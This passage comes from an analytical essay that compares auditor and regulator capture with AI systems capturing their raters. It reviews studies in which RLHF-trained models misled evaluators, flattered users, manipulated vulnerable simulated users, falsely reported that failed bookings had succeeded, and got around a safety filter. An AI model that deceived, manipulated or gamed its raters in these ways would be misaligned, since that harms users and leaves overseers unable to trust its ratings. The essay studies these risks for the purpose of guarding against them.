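No company in this example prefers a lenient auditor, and no auditor changes how they judge, so an investigator who examined the companies one by one would rightly clear them all. Yet the shift is lasting, favours the companies and happens through a change in who audits them. People may disagree about whether to call it capture, since no particular company influenced anyone. Investors still have reason to be concerned, even without intent, because the accounts are less reliable.

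Training on ratings can work the same way. Suppose one answer in ten happens to flatter the user, and a flattering answer beats a plain one in 60% of comparisons. If each round of training reproduced the mix of answers that won the previous round, more than half the answers would be flattering after 12 rounds. The process requires only some initial variation and a slight bias in the raters.

This also makes it harder to say whether an AI system has intentions. If raters approved every answer, training would not favour flattery, so the training process as a whole passes the behavioural test for intending approval. The market in the auditor example passes too, because the drift would stop if lenders funded every company regardless of its accounts. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, and they think it fits best where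 a system behaves like a rational agent. A finished model might keep flattering people out of habit even when its rating was certain, in which case it would fail the test even though its training process passed.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally how selection can produce influence that the individual learners were not supposed to seek. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's input data caused by the program's own behaviour. A news site can cause it by changing what its readers like or by driving some of them away. The shift may be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

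Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it is present but the learner would not act on it even with unlimited training. Changing the training method may reveal it.

One of their tests was a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice that improves the program's future circumstances, such as showing users something that will make them easier to please later.

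Ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, cooperation often took over. Each learner still optimized only for the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the copying took place, so selection had the same effect as foresight. Another standard method, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection, apparently because each action tended to resemble the one before it.

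Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose readers became more interested in whatever they saw and visited more often if they liked it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Often only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The simulation shows that a new training method can make a system exploit its users more, even if the measure of success stays the same. The researchers built the readers' tendency to change into the simulation, so the results are not evidence of how easily real readers change.

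Companies may run a similar process without naming it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts its recommender may favour versions that manipulate users over the long term, even if each version optimizes only a short-term measure.

### Misled evaluators and targeted users

Two experiments in 2024 looked for such effects in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on raters' judgements.) Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people judging reading answers had three minutes for each, while the 10 judging programs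 had ten minutes and could run the code.

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

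The trained models invented convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. The evaluators spent about as much time on these answers as on the earlier ones.

A later check cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. Wen replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full passages either, but Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other help.

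When they supplied the passages and made other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Even when they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result was therefore fragile, but they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task they found milder faults, including a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

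Carroll also worked on the other experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024). The researchers trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged them. Although nobody told the model to look for vulnerable users, it learned to encourage that 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice, because this earned the most approval.

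In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a faulty tool. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the failure. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

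These results show that training can produce behavior that exploits weaknesses in whoever gives the ratings, if those weaknesses exist. They do not show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Paid raters should also be harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

### Do the raters themselves change?

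Wen's evaluators saw the answers only after training had finished. They made more mistakes because the answers were more misleading, and nothing suggests that their standards had changed, so this was deception rather than capture. Most of Williams and colleagues' simulated users also kept the same standards throughout.

One of their settings, in which users asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, came closer to changing the rater. If the chatbot's advice led users to try it, they had a pleasant experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model's influence on the rater therefore fed back into training, but the researchers had scripted the pleasant experience and called the set-up unrealistic.

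*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI can change people's judgement. It reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to flatter or agree with them, or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

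The participants were real people, and the chatbot affected both their opinions and their ratings. But Cheng and colleagues measured their views of one conflict right after one conversation. To show capture, researchers would have to find that flattered people later judge other answers differently, and that training on those judgements makes the next model more flattering. A person newly convinced of being right might well give a lower rating to the next chatbot that disagrees, which would resemble the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, but the experiment did not test this.

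More flattery does not always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a more objective version and two more sycophantic ones. Users were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). But the ordinary assistant also averaged higher than both sycophantic versions on each measure. A developer who followed ratings like these would avoid making the assistant more objective, but would also have no reason to make it more sycophantic.

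### Users who stay and users who leave

A system can also shift its ratings by changing who gives them, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattery and approve of 90% of its flattering answers, while the other half approve of only 50%, so overall approval is 70%. Each month, 5% of the users who like flattery leave, along with 20% of the others. If nobody new joins, after a year 89% of the remaining users like flattery, and overall approval is about 85%.

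The developer would see satisfaction improve, and asking current users again would confirm it. Every rating is honest, but collecting more would not help because the people most likely to object have left. This counts as corrector capture because the system's behaviour has changed who corrects it. It is the random-auditor example with users in place of companies.

Some evidence supports the first step. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants also said they were more willing to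 return to the sycophantic chatbot.

However, both studies relied on a single choice or a stated intention. Neither followed users for months to see who left, or traced whose ratings went into a later model. The effect would also be weaker if new users replaced those who left, or if the developer paid a fixed panel of raters.

### What intent changes

Intent affects what happens when someone tries to stop capture. If a government in the auditor example reassigned every auditor at random each year, the share of companies with lenient auditors would immediately fall back to half. But companies that wanted leniency would start trying to influence their new auditors.

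The difference is less clear in AI training because training may continue after the developers add a safeguard. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot got past the filter, though no one showed that it had planned to. Some conversations in which it discouraged travel passed the filter and earned approval, so training led it to produce more of them. Selection can adapt to a safeguard like this if training continues and the safeguard misses something. Once training ends, a model that was planning to win approval might still adapt to a new safeguard mid-conversation, but a model that merely follows habits could not.

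A planning model would also have a reason to behave well whenever it recognized a test. But a test can miss bad behaviour even when the model has no plan to hide it. Williams and colleagues' models scored about the same as before on most standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting.

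The researchers also looked for intent in the reasoning one model wrote before answering. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often described a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues did not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Moral seduction poses a similar problem for anyone investigating an auditor.

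Finally, a system with a goal should keep pursuing it in new situations. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The program seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when experimenters put the coin right in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. A habit of pleasing raters might likewise fail outside the conditions that produced it, while a system with the goal of winning approval would find new ways to win it.

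However, habits can also spread to other tasks. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related tasks and sometimes to quite different ones. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts may come to treat its evaluator as a target separate from the task. Broader misbehaviour can follow, and some of it survives later safety training.

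### Is selection easier to fix?

Selection without intent has weaknesses. It needs variation and repeated rounds, and it can adapt to a safeguard only once that safeguard is in place. Developers can also stop it without predicting every form it might take, if they cut the path from influence to reward, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. Krueger and colleagues tried something similar by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, the next learner in that copy benefited. In the cooperation game, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level.

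But the same remedy did not work well on the simulated news site. Hiding an incentive is also fragile, because an engineer who changes the training method for unrelated reasons may reveal it again. Nobody can deter a process that has no intentions, either. The threat of a fine may stop an executive from pressuring an auditor, but in the auditor example the threat would matter only if it changed which companies survived.

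Selection is therefore easier to fix when developers know how influence reaches the reward and can block it. If they can only penalize the bad behaviour they recognize, training will favour whatever they miss, as it did with the booking chatbot. Selection may also produce intent. A model that plans how to win approval could outscore one that wins it only by habit, so training could end up favouring models with intentions even if none had them at the start.

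## Safeguards that kept overseers independent, and the evidence for them

An overseer usually becomes dependent because the party under scrutiny controls something the overseer wants, such as an appointment, a fee or a later job. A safeguard can change who picks the overseer, who pays, who checks the overseer's work, how long the relationship lasts, or what else the overseer may sell to the client. Governments have tried all five, but they have often changed several at once and for everyone on the same date, leaving no comparison group. The most useful evidence comes from a few cases in which some overseers worked under new rules while others remained under the old ones.

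### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have their emissions audited every year. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test another arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants around the state's two largest cities that had to hire a private auditor. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, they put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

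1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid every auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

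Toward the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. If this cluster had formed because plants controlled their pollution just enough to comply, or because officials set the limit to suit industry, the repeat readings would have shown it too. Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

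Many auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an ordinary audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

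Plants under the new system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits might have had little effect if the board had never acted on them.

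A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the average reduction. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Why the same auditors reported differently

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. Each firm had the same skills and scruples under both systems, but different incentives to report honestly. Under the ordinary system, a bad report could lose the firm its client, and a reputation for strictness could put off others. Under the new system, the report did not affect who hired the firm, and a back-check might expose a false report.

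This comparison shows that the new system did not merely attract more honest firms. It also counts against the idea that higher pay made auditors more honest by making them better off, since a better-off firm would have been more honest everywhere. However, auditors who invent readings do so knowingly, so the experiment is strong evidence that incentives can reduce deliberate falsehood, but weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein described in financial auditors.

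The results cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every treated plant received the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. Suppose a plant offers an auditor a payment of b for a false report, a back-check happens with probability q, and an auditor who fails one loses L. Honesty pays when

qL > b.

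If the chance of a back-check (q) is 20%, honesty is more profitable only when the auditor's loss (L) is more than five times the bribe (b). A generous fee increases L, because an auditor who is barred from the system loses more income. But without back-checks q is zero, so even a very high fee would not make honesty more profitable. Back-checks alone would deter less if plants still chose their auditors, because a lenient auditor could expect repeat business, which adds to b. If auditors were randomly assigned but their fee was too low to cover the cost of measurements, they would invent more readings.

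Two results suggest that pay for accuracy and back-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work at an ordinary plant had recently been back-checked became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too.

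### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but a court had created the audit system and had to approve any change to it. 3ie, which funded the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees in January 2015. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reading the reports themselves and that nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests the cause was a shortage of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

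Gujarat had therefore adopted a combination of measures that the experiment never tested. An official reviewing reports at a desk can notice figures that contradict each other, but can't detect an invented figure that is plausible. Random assignment and adequate fees may still have improved the audits, but the experiment measured the 80% reduction in false reports with the full package in place.

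Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but had adopted none by 2019. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which auditors are to be assigned to projects at random. The rules also bar auditors from checking a business in which they have a financial interest and from auditing their own earlier work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that the business assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

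### Changing who picks the auditor

Italy provides evidence on changing how auditors are appointed without paying them centrally. Professional auditors must approve every municipality's accounts, and mayors used to choose them. A 2011 law replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw, though municipalities continued to pay the auditors. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) measured the law's effects by comparing municipalities that had just received a randomly drawn auditor with others still waiting for one. This comparison was possible because each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors could not change that date.

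The draw broke up some close relationships between auditors and local governments. Before it, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% were reappointed for a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, all three figures were about 1% or lower. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their budget surpluses by 8%. They collected over 20% more property tax, mostly by taxing property that had previously escaped it, and did not cut spending. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports that the effects were significantly larger where the risk of capture had been highest.

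The law changed how auditors were appointed, but it also ended reappointment and brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the system. The new auditors explain part of the improvement, since small municipalities improved most when they drew one. But larger municipalities, which could receive only experienced auditors, also improved.

The outcomes are also less direct than those in Gujarat. Vannutelli measured whether municipal budgets moved toward what the national government wanted, and a town's residents might reasonably have wanted something else. A lottery also ignores auditors' expertise, even though the benefits were larger when the auditor had more of it. In 2019 large municipalities persuaded the government to let them choose the head of their auditing committee again.

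### Changing who pays for a bond rating

Moody's and S&P once charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

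S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. In the published version of the study, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, since those issuers had the most bargaining power or the most to gain.

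Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same two switches and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. The proposed reason is that companies share more private information with agencies they hire. Both studies could be right, because an agency might learn more about all its clients and still favour the most profitable ones.

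A comparison with Egan-Jones, a modern investor-paid agency, also gave mixed results. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's issuer-paid ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's, also issuer-paid, were less strict and no more accurate. The historical switch is good evidence that who pays affects ratings, but it doesn't show that charging investors would make ratings more accurate. Investors have their own interests, and one who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade. The fund in Gujarat avoided this problem because it had no stake in any plant's result.

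### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the inspection of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed four of the five things that can make an overseer dependent:

- **Who picks:** A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, hires the auditor.
- **Who checks:** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects accounting firms and can punish them.
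- **How long:** The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years. An accounting firm also cannot audit a company if one of its top financial executives worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- **What else:** Auditors may not sell their audit clients certain services, including internal audit and the design of financial computer systems.

The Act did not change who pays auditors. The effect of independent audit committees is hard to isolate because the requirement for them took effect alongside many others. In Lennox's American study, companies dismissed auditors even when their audit committees disapproved, which is a reason not to expect too much of independent committees.

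Researchers have learned the most about PCAOB inspections. Accounting firms used to review one another's work. Now PCAOB inspectors select audits, examine the files and look for places where the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and firms with fewer than 100 public clients at least every three years. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that, of the American regulators with inspection powers, only the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection. But it also argues that there is reason to suspect pressure on the PCAOB to go easy on the largest firms.

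Every American auditor of public companies came under the new system at about the same time, so Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States are also subject to inspection, but some governments did not let the PCAOB into their countries. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often than those it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before the inspections began.

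Countries that keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that began to matter only later. More warnings could also mean that auditors had become defensive rather than more accurate. DeFond and Lennox (2015) address the second concern in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*. When inspectors found more faults in how auditors examined financial controls, audit fees rose and the auditors issued more adverse opinions on those controls. The extra opinions went to companies that deserved them.

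Lamoreaux's study measures how the threat of inspection affects auditors. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first inspection improved audit quality further. The improvement appeared in foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States, which suggests that auditors carried better habits over to other work.

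### Whether investors noticed

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether inspections made investors trust company accounts more. If investors trust a profit figure, an unexpected change in it should move the share price further. The researchers estimated the strength of this response as the slope b in

R = a + bS,

where S is the difference between a company's profit and analysts' forecasts, and R is the unusual movement in its share price over the three days around the announcement.

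The PCAOB began with limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003, started full inspections in 2004, and took three years to reach all the smaller American firms. For large auditors, the comparison group was foreign companies traded in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. For small auditors, it was the clients of other small auditors still awaiting their first inspection.

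After inspections began, b, which measures how strongly share prices respond to a surprise, rose by almost 20%. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. The effect appeared mainly among profitable companies, which fits earlier evidence that investors respond little to losses because they expect them to be temporary.

Two findings suggest that investors were not just responding to other parts of the Act or to the scandals themselves. The increase was stronger among companies exempt from a major new rule on internal controls, and it was not concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients. The results for small auditors are particularly useful because those auditors' first inspections hardly overlapped with the Act's other changes. However, the study measures investors' confidence, and inspections could have raised confidence by more than they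 improved the audits. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an economic adviser to it, but the PCAOB did not fund the work.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect until shortly before an inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in inspections when it hired a PCAOB official in 2015. According to a 2019 SEC order, whose facts KPMG admitted, this official brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year. A second official who moved to KPMG obtained lists of planned inspections for 2016 and 2017 from a former colleague who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG.

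In 2016 KPMG staff used the list of audits due for inspection to reopen those files and improve them before the paperwork deadline. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received advance warning reported it and the firm told the authorities. KPMG dismissed several people and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

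A random check deters carelessness across all audits only if auditors don't know which ones will be checked. If every audit has a 20% chance of being checked, carelessness on any of them is risky. If the auditor knows the list, the chance is 100% for a fifth of the audits and zero for the rest, so the auditor only needs to be careful with that fifth. The inspection results then reflect the firm's best work and make the firm look better than it is. The leak came about a decade after the inspections that Gipper and colleagues studied, so it does not undermine their results, but it shows that a working system can fail without any change in its rules.

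The leak depended on the hope of a future job, which also made some patent examiners lenient. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues used back-checkers from colleges that were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so the back-checkers had less reason to please the plants or compete with the auditors. The researchers still warned that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

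### Limits on how long the relationship lasts

Rotation reduces what an auditor loses by offending a client. In the earlier example of a five-year contract, an auditor dismissed at the start of the third year would lose 18 in expected earnings, compared with only 6 at the start of the fifth. If the auditor must leave after the fifth year, the client can't offer more years of work. The disadvantage is that every new auditor has to learn the business, which cost 30 in the example, and may miss problems while learning.

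Some evidence fits this reasoning. Italy has long limited how many terms an accounting firm can audit a listed company. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors there became more cautious in their last term, when they could no longer hope for renewal. Among Italian municipalities, Vannutelli found that the random draw had less effect where the outgoing auditor was already in a second term, which suggests that these auditors had been less eager to please the mayor. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied partner rotation within firms in China and found that auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Departing partners may have been more careful because they expected their successors to look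 through the files.

Gujarat's old audit system shows that rotation alone is not a reliable safeguard. On paper, firms could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. When clients choose the next auditor, a firm that loses one client to rotation still needs a reputation that will attract another.

A cooling-off period restricts moves between overseer and client. Its likely benefit depends on what the person brings with them. The inspection lists that the first PCAOB official brought to KPMG would have been useless after a one-year wait. But a wait would not have stopped the employee who leaked later lists while still at the PCAOB, and it only postpones any reward for leniency. The patent study is a reason to try such limits, but it did not test whether a delay weakens the hope of a job.

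### Limits on other sales, and disclosure

The disputed fee studies give only weak support for banning auditors from consulting, even on internal audit and the design of financial systems, two services the Act banned. The rationale for a ban is clearer where auditors would otherwise check their own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on the people being advised to allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment shows that disclosure can make advice worse, though it used strangers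 and small sums, and a professional investor might do better.

### A seat for a third party

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed bringing public-interest groups into regulation. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A firm would then have to win over both the group and the regulator. To keep the group itself from being captured, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested letting rival groups compete for its place.

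The proposal rests mainly on theory. Laffont and Tirole's model gives one reason for caution, since a group that gains from concealment may not want the regulator to reveal what it knows. Gujarat is a partial example of the power to sue. Farmers there sued the state government in 1995 over waste in an irrigation canal, which forced the state to set up its audit system, but the audits were unreliable until the auditors' incentives were changed.

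### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they work, not by how much good they might do. Cooling-off periods, for example, rank low partly because nobody has tested them well.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks together | Randomized experiment in Gujarat | Two years in one state, with no way to separate the parts |
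| 2 | Random assignment without central payment | Staggered reform in Italian municipalities | Measures budgets, not the accuracy of audits |
| 3 | Outside inspection of auditors | Several comparisons of inspected and uninspected auditors | Indirect measures of quality, and vulnerable to leaks |
| 4 | Changing who pays | S&P's switch in 1974 | Disagreement over whether ratings became less accurate |
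| 5 | Pay for accuracy | Jump in reported pollution in Gujarat's second year | No randomized comparison, and needs a reliable check |
| 6 | Rotation | Greater caution near the end of a term | Did not prevent false reports in Gujarat's old system |
| 7 | Bans on consulting | Studies of audit fees | Conflicting results |
| 8 | Independent audit committees | Disapproval of suspicious dismissals | Companies dismissed the auditors anyway |
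| 9 | Cooling-off periods | Evidence that future jobs affect decisions | No direct test of a waiting period |
| 10 | A seat for public-interest groups | Theory and individual cases | The group may have its own reasons to conceal |
| 11 | Disclosure of conflicts | Laboratory experiment | Disclosure made the advice worse |

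## Where the comparison between firms and AI systems breaks down

The auditors in Gujarat became more honest because they wanted fees and feared losing them. A language model neither pays its raters nor fears a fine, so lessons from firms may not apply to it. The case for applying them is an argument from analogy:

1. Companies under pressure to score well have often influenced the regulators and auditors who judge them, making those judgements less reliable.
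2. AI developers train systems to score well with raters.
3. The conditions that let companies influence their overseers also hold in AI training.
4. So AI systems will probably influence their raters, making the ratings less reliable.

The record of banks, auditors and patent examiners supports the first premise, and the second describes how training on feedback works. The third is doubtful. A difference between companies and AI systems matters only if it affects one of these premises, and a difference that gives the AI system more influence than a company would have may strengthen the conclusion.

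The analogy matters only for an AI system's influence on its raters, because an AI company's influence on its outside evaluators is a direct example of the problem already seen between firms and their regulators or auditors.

### Differences that make AI feedback easier to protect

A chatbot cannot offer its rater a job, a fee or a campaign contribution. This rules out the prospect of a job, which made patent examiners lenient toward future employers, and most of what Stigler thought industries offered politicians. But people can be biased without such incentives. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, advisers on a fixed fee still favoured the side they advised, and a rater may simply enjoy being flattered. The developer also pays the raters and could stop hiring the strict ones.

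Examiners at the New York Fed depended on bankers' goodwill, but a paid rater can score an AI system's answer without interacting with the system or knowing which model wrote the answer. This protection disappears when the raters are ordinary users, some of whom talk to the same chatbot every day.

Developers can also copy a system and test it repeatedly. Agarwal and colleagues needed 15 years of alternating bank examinations to compare state and federal supervisors, and each bank could change between examinations. AI researchers can put the same model in the same situation dozens of times and change one thing. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether teams of AI agents behave as well as single agents. They ran ten business consulting tasks 15 times each and two programming tasks 50 times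 each. The teams served the business goal better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely.

An AI model had graded the consulting proposals, so the researchers gave 74 of them to people who did not know which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85. A stored answer does not change, so it can be graded again at any time. A regulator can seldom get a second opinion like this, because the evidence changes. Gujarat's back-checkers, for example, had to return to a plant within a couple of weeks.

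Suppose raters approved 40% of a fixed set of answers in January and a similar group approved 55% of the same set in June. Because the answers were the same, the raters' standards probably changed. We still could not tell whether the model caused the change or which group was right. The people in Shen and colleagues' check were crowdworkers, so their agreement with the AI grader shows that ordinary people saw the same difference, but it does not show that an expert would.

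Being able to inspect a model helps its developer less than it might seem to. An auditor sees the documents that a client hands over, while a developer has every number inside the model. But having those numbers is different from understanding the computation the model performs with them, as Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*.

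Finally, developers can retrain an AI system. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress has to leave an efficient firm some profit because it cannot change the firm's goals. A developer can change a system's behaviour without paying it, though not very precisely. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares specifying a reward to writing a contract that cannot cover every situation, which leaves developers unsure what the system is optimizing. Retraining also depends on ratings, so it is no more reliable than the raters.

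### Differences that make it harder to protect

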